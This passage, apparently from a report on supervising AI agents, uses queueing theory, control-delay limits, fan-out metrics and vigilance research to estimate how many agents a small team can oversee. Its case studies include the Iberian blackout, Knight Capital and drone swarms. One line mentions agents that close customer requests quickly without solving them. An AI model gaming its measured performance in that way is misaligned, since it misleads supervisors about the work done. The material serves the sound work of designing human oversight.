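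The invented group of three people and 50 agents has so far had a single review time of three minutes. Suppose instead that three minutes is the median time from the first sign of a wrong action to the moment its reversal has worked, and that nobody has to wait in a queue. Suppose also that the times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.8. About two-thirds of responses then take between 1.3 and 6.7 minutes. The share that arrives too late is:

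P(too late) = 1 − Φ(ln(time available / median) / 0.8)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which any spreadsheet can calculate.

| Time available (minutes) | Share of responses that come too late |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 8 | 11% |
| 6 | 19% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 3 | 50% |

With the full ten minutes, about one response in 15 comes too late. If the first sign appears five minutes after the action, only five minutes remain, and more than one response in four comes too late. The mean response time is 4.1 minutes, so comparing the mean with a five-minute deadline would wrongly suggest that the group had time to spare.

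The choice of distribution also matters, particularly for rare events. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would also put the share above ten minutes at 7%, but it would put the share above 20 minutes at only about one in 40,000, compared with about one in 110 for the lognormal. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted their 520 means better than a normal one, though this is weaker evidence than a fit to individual responses would be. Confirming the far tail would require a large number of observations.

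With ten minutes available, the group could bring late responses down to 1% by cutting its median response time from three minutes to about a minute and a half. It could get the same result by keeping the median at three minutes and reducing the log standard deviation from 0.8 to about 0.5, which would shorten the slow responses.

### How delay makes control unstable

People who continually adjust a system have a problem beyond meeting deadlines, because a late correction responds to a state that no longer exists. Suppose an operator sees a growing backlog of customer requests and starts ten extra servers, which take three minutes to come into use. The backlog is still growing a minute later, so the operator starts ten more, and then another ten. Once all 30 are running, the service has far too much capacity, and the operator begins shutting servers down just as demand picks up again. Each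 decision looks reasonable on the screen, but together they increase the swings between too little capacity and too much.

Control engineers can say how much delay is too much in a simple case. Let x be a deviation that grows by itself at a rate λ, and let the controller push back in proportion to the deviation it saw τ minutes earlier:

dx/dt = λx(t) − kx(t − τ)

The constant k is the strength of the correction. If k is smaller than λ, the correction is too weak and the deviation keeps growing. If k is too large, the correction overshoots, and because the controller learns of the overshoot only after the delay, the swings increase. A workable strength exists between these limits only if:

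λτ < 1

The limit follows from the case where the system oscillates with constant amplitude. In that case, k cos(ωτ) = λ and k sin(ωτ) = ω, where ω is the frequency of the oscillation. Dividing the second equation by the first, and then both sides by ωτ, gives tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(λτ). For the first such oscillation, the left-hand side is greater than 1, so λτ must be less than 1.

The range of workable corrections narrows well before λτ reaches the limit. When λτ is 0.5, the correction can be from 1 to about 2.5 times as strong as the growth. At 0.9, it has to be between 1 and 1.17 times as strong, which would be difficult for a person to judge by eye.

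A deviation with doubling time D has a growth rate of ln 2 / D. With a delay of three minutes, the condition becomes:

D > 3 × ln 2 ≈ 2.1 minutes

The invented group therefore could not use proportional corrections to hold a disturbance that doubles faster than about every two minutes, even though one person could in principle take in enough information to contain 50 faults that double every minute. This limit assumes the median response time of three minutes, but about one response in 20 takes longer than 11 minutes. If the delay were always 11 minutes, the group could hold only a disturbance that doubles no faster than about every eight minutes.

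The condition applies to a system that behaves linearly and a controller who reacts only to the size of the deviation. A controller who can accurately predict where the deviation is heading can tolerate a longer delay. Stopping an agent also differs from adjusting it, because a stop has to arrive in time but doesn't have to be the right size. The condition is most useful for tasks in which people make repeated corrections, such as balancing load, setting prices or keeping a fleet evenly spread.

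*A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research* (Jex, McDonnell and Phatak, 1966) measured the same limit in people. Operators used a control stick to keep a marker centred while it became steadily more unstable. The score is the growth rate at which the operator loses control. Practised operators typically reach around 6 per second, at which a deviation doubles in a little over a tenth of a second. By the formula, that corresponds to an effective delay of about 0.17 seconds. This is somewhat less than a simple reaction time, because people who track continuously can anticipate a little and need not start a fresh response to each movement. The operators had one marker, a direct control and their full attention, so the score is close to the best that a person can do by hand. A supervisor who reads messages and types commands has a delay hundreds or thousands of times longer.

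### Markets that move within a second

Some processes end before a person can respond. *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology beyond Human Response Time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) reports 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in US share prices from 2006 to early 2011. In each one, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds.

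Johnson and colleagues put the time a person needs to notice danger and physically react at about one second. A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and she knows a chessboard far better than a trader knows an unexplained price movement. Johnson and colleagues argue that below this timescale the market enters a new, all-machine phase. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) dispute the mechanism in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blaming market rules and a type of order that sweeps through several exchanges at once. On either account, people could have prevented such a crash only by changing the rules or the software beforehand.

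The crash of 6 May 2010 was slower, but still too fast for people to diagnose. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describe it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started an automated programme to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The contracts' price fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes from 2:41 p.m. In 14 seconds near the end, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

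At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to recover. In five seconds a person can make several simple reactions but can't work out why a market is falling. The two agencies took nearly five months to publish their explanation. The safeguard helped because its designers had decided in advance when it should act, so nobody had to understand the crash first.

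The pause covered only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. Whether halts are a good remedy in other systems depends on whether those systems can stop safely.

### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts, who found no single cause (*Expert Panel Final Report*, 2026). Their report describes a loop in which high voltage made generators disconnect. This removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose again and more generators disconnected.

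The timeline below combines the panel's times with Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the full report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power oscillates across the grid, and operators damp the oscillations |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
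| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Operators had 79 seconds between the start of the rise and the loss of synchronism, and only 22 seconds after the first large disconnection. A driver could take over a car several times in 79 seconds, but a grid operator has to recognise a pattern across a whole country, choose among many pieces of equipment and switch them.

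That equipment included shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power (the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work). Spain's operators connected and disconnected them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the panel found that switching by hand took too long to connect the rest. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations pushed the voltage too low. Their measures against the oscillations worked, but also raised the voltage. These corrections suited the grid's condition at the time but left it less prepared for the voltage rise that followed.

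The time available depends heavily on which event counts as the first sign. ENTSO-E's experts saw the first significant voltage variations at 10:30, two hours before the collapse. Counting from then, operators had ample time to connect more reactors or bring in other generators, but they could not tell from the variations alone how little reserve was left. According to pv magazine, the report found that operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators were supplying. An assessor should therefore ask which signs people could see and interpret, as well as when the measurements began to change.

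Faster switching might not have been enough. Before the final report, Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, argued that its reactors had worked correctly but, as static equipment, could not compensate for power stations that failed to make the continuous voltage adjustments the rules required. The company had an interest in defending its equipment, since others were blaming it. The expert panel found fault with several generators, but it also recommended automatic control of the reactors. Power Magazine reports that the panel's simulations suggest larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

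The automatic defence plans in both countries also failed to stop it, although they worked as designed. Engineers had built them mainly for a shortage of generation, which makes the grid's frequency fall. The plans responded by disconnecting customers, which does not correct excessive voltage.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Quick reactions would have made little difference to Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old, defective function, which the new software's orders switched on. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., that server began sending orders without checking whether earlier ones had already filled the customer's request. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four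 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

The first sign came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system sent a group of staff the first of 97 e-mails that named the trading system and an error with the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. People had almost an hour and a half from the first e-mail to prevent all of the damage.

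Senior staff did notice the second sign, a large volume of shares building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened. They could not quickly tell where the shares came from, because the account collected positions from several sources. Their monitoring tool showed the positions but not the limits, so staff had to remember the limits themselves. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate reports that morning.

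The technology team then tried to find the fault while the system continued trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC does not break down the 45 minutes, but it reports that staff first noticed the problem when the market opened. Most of the time must therefore have gone on understanding the fault and deciding what to do. Noticing it a minute sooner would have prevented only a small part of the loss.

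Knight's staff could have stopped the harm without knowing its cause by disconnecting the system from the market. Knight had no procedure telling them when to do this, and the SEC concluded that the technology team needed clear guidance on it. Disconnecting a major broker also turns away customers, so people may hesitate while they still hope for a smaller repair. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans with Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* includes prepared routines among its six guidelines for planning work with agents. A routine for Knight could have set a loss or position size at which staff had to disconnect first and investigate afterwards.

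### Time margins in nuclear regulation

ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American Nuclear Society standard first issued in 1984, sets minimum response times for safety-related operator actions in nuclear plants. A plant's designer may rely on an operator for such an action only if an accident leaves at least that much time. If it leaves less, the plant must perform the action automatically. The minimum times are deliberately long, and a good crew might well respond faster.

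The NRC applied similar reasoning to fires in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions in Response to Fire* (NUREG-1852, 2007), which distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and the plant's owner must demonstrate this. To call the action reliable, the owner must also show that enough time is left over to cover what a demonstration cannot reproduce, such as a smoke-filled corridor, a missing key or a crew slower than the one that took part.

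For the invented group, a demonstration in which one person reverses a wrong action in three minutes would show that the task is feasible within ten. It would provide little evidence of reliability, because half of all responses are assumed to take longer than three minutes. A fixed allowance of six minutes, double the demonstrated time, would be too short for 19% of responses. Covering 99% of them would take a little over 19 minutes, which is more than six times the median and almost twice the time available. The margin therefore has to be based on the spread of response times. With ten minutes available, an assessor applying the nuclear approach could not count on these three people to prevent a serious and irreversible error.

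## Working out how many agents one person can supervise

The share of late responses calculated so far assumes that somebody is free whenever an agent needs attention. With three people and 50 agents, the right person is often busy with another agent, and the time an agent spends waiting counts toward the same ten minutes. The number of agents per person therefore matters as much as how fast each person works. Robotics researchers have calculated that number since the early 2000s, starting from how long a person can leave a robot alone.

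### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich observe in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that a robot's performance declines the longer its user ignores it. Neglect time is how long an agent performs acceptably unattended, and interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to an acceptable level. Their example is a simple robot that drives in a given direction until it reaches a tree or a rock, then stops. It has a shorter neglect time in dense woodland than in an open field, so neglect time depends on both the agent and its task.

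Each agent takes up a fixed share of a person's attention:

attention demand = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can supervise before agents sit idle or go unwatched. It is one divided by the attention demand:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. It occupies its supervisor for two minutes in every 22, so the fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, is 11. After helping one agent, the supervisor has 20 minutes to help ten others before the first needs help again.

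That schedule works only if the agents take turns. Olsen and Goodrich give other reasons why people fall short of the calculated number. Supervisors have to remember the state of every robot, and each interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows. Extra robots are also useless when there is too little work or room for them. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues consider a robot's autonomy and its interface design together, because both determine how much free time a person has for other robots.

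Neglect time and interaction time are both hard to measure. Slowing an agent down can lengthen its neglect time without getting any more work done, and people spend much of the interaction time thinking, which a record of mouse clicks doesn't capture. Olsen and Goodrich therefore suggest measuring fan-out directly. An experimenter can add robots until the total output stops rising, which takes many trials, or give people more robots than they can use and count at intervals how many are performing acceptably. For software agents, acceptable performance has to include doing the right thing, because an agent can close customer requests quickly without solving them, just as a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end.

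People may also leave an agent alone for a longer or shorter time than it could manage. Olsen and Goodrich noticed that users who don't trust a robot step in sooner. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, doctoral dissertation, University of West Florida, 2025) splits neglect time into the robot's capability and the person's attention strategy. Potential fan-out is the upper limit under ideal conditions, and actual fan-out depends on how well capability and attention match. In three experiments, this model predicted measured fan-out significantly better than older models, which overestimated it.

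By the simple formula, a supervisor who leaves the 20-minute agent alone for five minutes at a time can handle only 3.5 such agents. Leaving each agent for 40 minutes raises the number to 21, but each will have been performing badly for 20 minutes by the time it is checked. More capable agents therefore won't raise the fan-out of a supervisor who keeps checking them at the old interval.

### Agents that wait for attention

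Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the calculation. Drones wait while the operator works out what to do about them, while the operator deals with another drone, and while the operator hasn't noticed that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell count working out what to do as part of interaction time and add the rest as waiting time:

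fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 20 minutes of neglect, two of interaction and two of waiting, the fan-out falls from 11 to 6.

In a test of the idea, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones. Each person used one of four kinds of software support in two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and the other with 13. Failing to notice that a drone needed help accounted for 63% of the drones' waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including waiting time in the calculation cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

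The most automated version armed and fired the drones' weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Its users still lost 36%, because they overlooked other problems. The version that highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule did worst. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones they already had. Only three people used each version, so the ranking is uncertain, but it is a reason not to assume that more advice always increases capacity.

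The revised formula counts all waiting as operator time. This makes sense when an operator sits idle, unaware of a problem. But when one drone waits because the operator is helping another, the formula counts some minutes twice. Cummings and Mitchell intended it as a rough upper limit, not a forecast. A queueing model is more suitable when drones wait mostly because the operator is busy.

### Referrals as a queue

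A person's review capacity is the number of referrals he or she can examine properly in an hour. At three minutes a review, it is 20. Each agent in the invented group refers two actions an hour, so one person can review the referrals from ten agents, and the three people together can review those from 30. The fan-out formula also gives ten agents per person, based on 27 minutes of neglect and three minutes of interaction for each agent.

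But the group has 50 agents, which send 100 referrals an hour to people who can review 60, so the backlog grows by 40 an hour. After about ten and a half minutes, a new referral has to wait seven minutes, the longest it can wait and still be reviewed in time. After an eight-hour shift, 320 referrals are waiting, and a new one would wait more than five hours. In practice, reviewers would probably start approving actions without examining them, which would shorten the queue but defeat the purpose of review.

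Utilisation is the share of working time that incoming tasks need, calculated as the arrival rate divided by the capacity. Here it is 167%, and above 100% the queue keeps growing. Below 100%, the length of the wait depends on how irregular the arrivals and review times are. If referrals came at even intervals and every review took exactly three minutes, none would wait even at 95% utilisation. Real referrals wait because they come in clusters and some take much longer to review.

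The Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang worked out the effect for telephone exchanges. His formula, now called Erlang C, assumes that requests arrive independently at random, and that the time each takes follows an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. Let a be the arrival rate multiplied by the mean review time, which is the average number of reviewers at work, and let ρ be the utilisation. With three reviewers, the chance C that a new referral finds them all busy is:

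C = X / (1 + a + a²/2 + X), where X = (a³/6) / (1 − ρ)

mean wait = C / (capacity − arrival rate)

At 42 referrals an hour, a is 2.1 and ρ is 0.7, which makes C 49%. Dividing 0.49 by the spare capacity of 18 referrals an hour gives a mean wait of about 1.6 minutes. The table shows results from the same formulas at other arrival rates. Its last column gives the total time for waiting and review.

| Referrals an hour | Utilisation | Mean wait (minutes) | Reviews not finished within ten minutes |
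|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 42 | 70% | 1.6 | 11% |
| 48 | 80% | 3.2 | 20% |
| 54 | 90% | 8.2 | 42% |
| 57 | 95% | 18 | 64% |

At 57 referrals an hour, the average referral is past the ten-minute deadline before anyone opens it, even though the three people could in principle review them all. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier shares of late responses, which were calculated assuming lognormal times from the first sign of a problem to a completed reversal.

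Waits grow so steeply because only spare capacity can clear a backlog. Suppose six extra referrals arrive in a burst. When referrals normally arrive at 42 an hour, the reviewers can handle 18 more than that, so they catch up in about 20 minutes. At 57 an hour they can handle only three more, so catching up takes two hours, and another burst will probably come before then. Quiet spells don't make up for this, because reviewers can't review referrals before they arrive.

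Erlang C probably underestimates how long software agents wait for help, because it assumes that their requests arrive independently. One change to the service can make many copies of the same agent ask for help at once, and the waits are then longer than those in the table.

### The evidence for a limit of 70%

Cummings and Mitchell state that several studies found significantly worse performance when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. This is the usual basis for a working limit of about 70%. The studies predate agents built on language models, and 70% is unlikely to be the exact point at which performance drops in every job.

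Queueing theory supports leaving reviewers some spare time, but it gives no particular reason to set the limit at 70%. The wait at a given utilisation depends heavily on how many people share the queue. If each of the three reviewers handled only their own third of the 42 referrals, the mean wait would be seven minutes instead of 1.6, because one reviewer could be idle while another had a backlog. Seven people sharing all 100 referrals would each be busy 71% of the time, and the mean wait would be about half a minute. A large team could therefore exceed 70% without long waits, but its members would still be working at a pace associated with worse performance in the studies.

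Small errors in the estimated review time also affect waits much more when reviewers are busy. If a review takes three and a half minutes on average instead of three, the mean wait at 42 referrals an hour rises from 1.6 to 4.3 minutes. At 48 an hour, it rises from 3.2 to about 15 minutes.

Workload itself can cause such a change. Gupta and Srivastava (2022), in *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues*, model a person who can review each task with normal or high care, skip it, or rest. Careful reviews earn more but take longer and tire the reviewer faster, and a tired reviewer takes longer over the next task. The best policy depends on both the length of the queue and the reviewer's mental state, and careful review is not always best. Gupta and Srivastava chose the model's numbers for illustration and did not test it on people, but the model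 shows how a queue can slow down the person working through it, an effect that Erlang C leaves out.

People with time to spare can also attend to things that no agent has referred to them. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, had 48 volunteers search for simulated bombs and mines with up to 14 robots, alone or in pairs. People in pairs actively controlled over 35% fewer robots each than people working alone. In the harder version of the task, they also answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reported less time pressure. But a pair found only about 30 mines between them, compared with 28 for one person alone, which Whetten and colleagues attribute partly to the remaining mines being harder to find. The experiment shows that controlling fewer robots leaves people with spare attention, but not that they will use it to do the main task better.

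If the invented group spends at most 70% of its time on referrals, it can handle 42 an hour, which is what 21 agents produce. Each person could therefore supervise seven agents, rather than the nearly 17 they have now. The remaining 30% gives the three people a combined 54 minutes an hour. The 21 agents write 42,000 words of log in an hour, and at Brysbaert's average reading speed, they could read less than a third of it in that time. The agents also take 378 actions an hour that they do not refer to anyone. The estimate of seven agents each would therefore be too high if people had to check the rest of the agents' work as well as handle referrals.

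### One commander and more than 100 robots

Field trials by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seem to contradict such low numbers. Its OFFSET programme tested swarms of small drones and ground robots at army training sites built to resemble towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes one team's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One person, the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset and directed the whole swarm from a three-dimensional map. The team had about 200 physical vehicles and could add simulated ones. Julie Adams said in an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that more than 100 vehicles were out at the same time.

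Adams and colleagues measured commanders' workload with wearable sensors and a noise meter. Every five seconds, software estimated mental, auditory and physical load from features such as changes in heart rate and posture. It detected speech separately. The team had no direct measure of visual load, so they took it from a model. The software combined these estimates into a single score, counting 60 or more as overload and less than 25 as too little work. It classified 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates as overload, which is roughly half an hour out of about 17 hours. Adams also asked the commanders to rate their own workload every ten minutes.

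Although the average was low, Adams said in the interview that the overload typically came in spells of three to five minutes during very stressful situations, such as a day when high winds caused problems for the vehicles. Commanders were also most likely to have to intervene at those times. Both commanders told her that they had never felt unable to continue, and they completed their missions.

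Both had also helped develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week, so the trial is weak evidence of how a newly trained operator would cope. The software that estimated their workload was trained on a laboratory simulation of supervising a single aircraft. Other people changed the drones' batteries and revived vehicles that the simulated enemy had disabled. Adams and colleagues have good evidence that one expert can run such a swarm for hours. Most importantly for an assessor, though, a tolerable workload does not show that one person can check what 100 robots do and catch one doing something wrong.

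### What commanders give up by directing groups

The commander managed so many vehicles by rarely directing them individually. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan in phases, and the commander started each phase with a virtual button. Between phases, the commander could choose a "play", such as surveying a building, and let the software pick suitable vehicles nearby. The drones avoided obstacles on their own, returned to base when finished, and requested a replacement when their batteries ran low. Adams said that workload rose while a commander adjusted a play and dropped once the vehicles had their orders, while starting a prepared plan hardly changed it.

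The fan-out formula still applies if each group counts as one agent. With 20 minutes of neglect and two of interaction, a person could direct 11 groups of ten robots, or 110 robots in all. But the two minutes now have to cover ten robots, an average of 12 seconds each. A display that summarizes the group can also hide the one robot that is in trouble, and an order to the whole group may suit most of the robots but be wrong for one.

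Perkins's experiments confirm the trade-off: group commands are necessary for large numbers of agents, but they make it harder for the operator to see what each agent is doing (observability) and to steer it (directability). The OFFSET interface partly addressed this by letting commanders point at a vehicle to see its battery level, current task and planned route, or give an order to that vehicle alone. Doing so took longer than leaving the choice to the software, so nobody could do it routinely for 100 vehicles.

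Grouping software agents helps a supervisor with only some kinds of decision. A supervisor can pause every agent that works on the payment system with one command, just as a swarm commander can recall every drone. But approving one agent's change to a database doesn't settle whether another agent should restart a server. The supervisor still has to review referrals about unrelated actions separately, so the large numbers from OFFSET can't replace the queue calculation for the invented group.

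### Developers who run several coding agents

Programmers now face the same problem when they run several coding agents at once. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 experienced developers in one research organisation who did this regularly. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. The most anyone had run in an ordinary setup was eight, although one developer described delegating small, separate tasks to 20 cloud sessions. They mostly started extra sessions to fill the time while they waited for an agent to finish. One developer who ran five or six reported nearly always answering the agents' questions or redirecting them, which suggests a utilisation close to 100%.

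Developers missed moments when an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what. Cummings and Mitchell found the same delays from unnoticed problems in their work on drones. Long and colleagues built a tool to reduce these delays. It helps developers divide work into tasks that don't interfere with one another, keeps a record of each session, and shows on one screen which agents need attention.

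Sixteen developers tried matched sets of short coding tasks with and without the tool. With it, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at their busiest moment. They also reported less effort in keeping track and less switching between contexts. Neither their sense of control nor their ratings of how well they could redirect an agent improved significantly, though a modest improvement could have gone undetected with only 16 people. Better displays may well let people keep more agents busy without helping them judge the agents' work.

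Reading the code takes much longer than keeping track of the sessions. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a person reading with concentration covers 20 to 40. At those rates, a person needs between three and a half and ten minutes to read what an agent writes in one minute. One agent writing less than a third of the time would fully occupy a developer who read every line. Developers who run three agents at once must therefore rely on tests, summaries or samples to check much of the code, and their fan-out depends on how much they are willing to leave unread.

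## Allowing for attention that falls during repeated checking

A person who can examine 20 referrals an hour may not examine the last as carefully as the first. The queue calculation doesn't include this difference, because it counts an approval after a glance the same as one after three minutes' thought. An assessor therefore also needs to know the catch rate, which is the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a reviewer stops, and how it changes as checking continues. The catch rate can fall because reviewers have been watching for too long, rarely find anything, or have come to trust the machine. These causes often act together, but a rest that fixes one may not fix another.

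### Watching for too long

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching for submarines missed more of them the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, describes the test Mackworth designed. A pointer moved round a blank white surface in equal steps, one a second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every hundred movements.

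After the first half hour, participants missed more skips, and they did not recover while the session lasted. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone call an hour into the session, urging participants to try harder, also sharply improved performance, but warning them when to expect more skips had no effect.

Shalev calls the fall drastic, but *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter written with tank crews in mind, puts it at about 10% after 30 minutes, with a slower decline afterwards. It also reports that in many later experiments at least half of the loss came within the first 15 minutes. People detect fewer signals when the harmless events around them come faster, so faults are harder to spot in a log that scrolls quickly, even if it contains no more of them. Some experimenters found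 little or no decline over several hours when people watched displays with six to 36 sources, but those people missed signals throughout. Supervising many agents may be more like watching those displays than watching Mackworth's clock. If so, an assessor should not assume that a steady catch rate is a good one.

People also take longer to detect changes as a session goes on. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, found a significant slowdown when it tested 52 people for two hours on a simulated air traffic display. If a supervisor has ten minutes to reverse a wrong action, a delay in noticing it leaves less time to act.

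Psychologists disagree about what exactly declines. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people decide whether they have seen something, separates an observer's sensitivity, d′, from the criterion, c, which is how much evidence the observer wants before reporting a signal. In its simplest form:

signals caught = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarms = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. A higher c means fewer reports, both correct ones and false alarms. The invented figures below show how three changes can each lower the catch rate by the same amount.

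| Observer (invented) | Signals caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, with d′ = 2 and c = 0 | 84% | 16% |
| Less willing to report, c = 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Less able to tell signals apart, d′ = 1 | 69% | 31% |
| Not looking 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

An assessor who records only missed faults cannot tell these observers apart, but counting the harmless actions they reject can help. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that people often become less willing to report signals, perhaps because they learn how rare signals are, and that they lose sensitivity mainly in very demanding tasks. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, concludes that no single explanation is likely to cover every case. It also warns that lapses of attention, or very low false-alarm rates, can make an observer's sensitivity appear to fall when it has not.

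### Hardly ever finding anything

Mackworth's participants could miss a skip by looking away for a second, but a referral stays on the screen until somebody deals with it, like an X-ray image of a suitcase. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction between vigilance tests and screening. Experts who screen images decide when to move on, but they can still miss a great deal.

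*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in simulated baggage images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Searchers who seldom find anything give up sooner. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, they inspect less of the image before answering that nothing is there, and they never look at many of the targets they miss.

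Some misses are hasty responses. After a long run of "absent" answers, people may press the same key again before they have properly decided. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that Fleck and Mitroff reduced the effect by letting people correct their last response. But haste cannot explain every miss. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group later forced people to respond more slowly and found no improvement. A chance to take back an approval would probably help a reviewer who clicked too soon, but not one who never looked at the dangerous part of the command.

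Experts are also affected in their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 together. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during ordinary screening than in this later review.

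It can be reasonable to demand more evidence for a rare event. If p is the share of cases that are faulty, a reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of errors low should reject a case when:

how many times likelier the evidence is if the case is faulty > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

When 1% of actions are faulty (p = 1%), a reviewer who regards misses and false alarms as equally bad should reject only on evidence that is more than 99 times as likely to appear with a faulty action as with a sound one. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 0.1, and the reviewer should reject on slight suspicion. Reviewers who treat each needless rejection as a mistake can therefore be right about nearly every action and still let through the few faulty ones.

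In the earlier calculation for the invented group, 10 of 1,000 actions were wrong, the same 1% as in Wolfe's harder condition. At the recommended 42 referrals an hour, three people would see 336 in an eight-hour shift, about 3.4 of them wrong. One wrong action would get past them about every four shifts if they missed 7%, and about every shift if they missed 30%. These miss rates are only an illustration, because reading a server command is different from searching an image. Even so, testing reviewers on referrals that were half faulty would probably overestimate how many faults they catch at work.

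### Trusting a machine that has worked so far

A supervisor who is alert and good at finding faults may still not look for them. Psychologists call it complacency when people check automation too little because it has been reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh wrote a well-known paper on it in 1993, but engineers knew of the problem earlier. Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively if it has been working acceptably for a long time. She added that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

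When faults are rare, people search each case less thoroughly, and complacency can lead them to skip cases altogether. Complacency is hard to recognise as a failure because it usually benefits the person's other work. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own check, occurs later, when the person has the output and must make a decision. A break like the one in Mackworth's experiment would probably do little for any of these problems, since faults would still be as rare afterwards and the machine's record as good.

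Checking a reliable agent less often is sensible up to a point, because it frees time to check less reliable ones. But it is hard to know how reliable an agent is. Suppose one of the invented group's agents has taken 1,000 actions, about six shifts' work, without an error. By a standard statistical rule, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or roughly one wrong action every two shifts at 160 actions a shift. The record is also weak evidence of how the agent will behave after a software update or on a task it has not done before.

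### Approving one prompt after another

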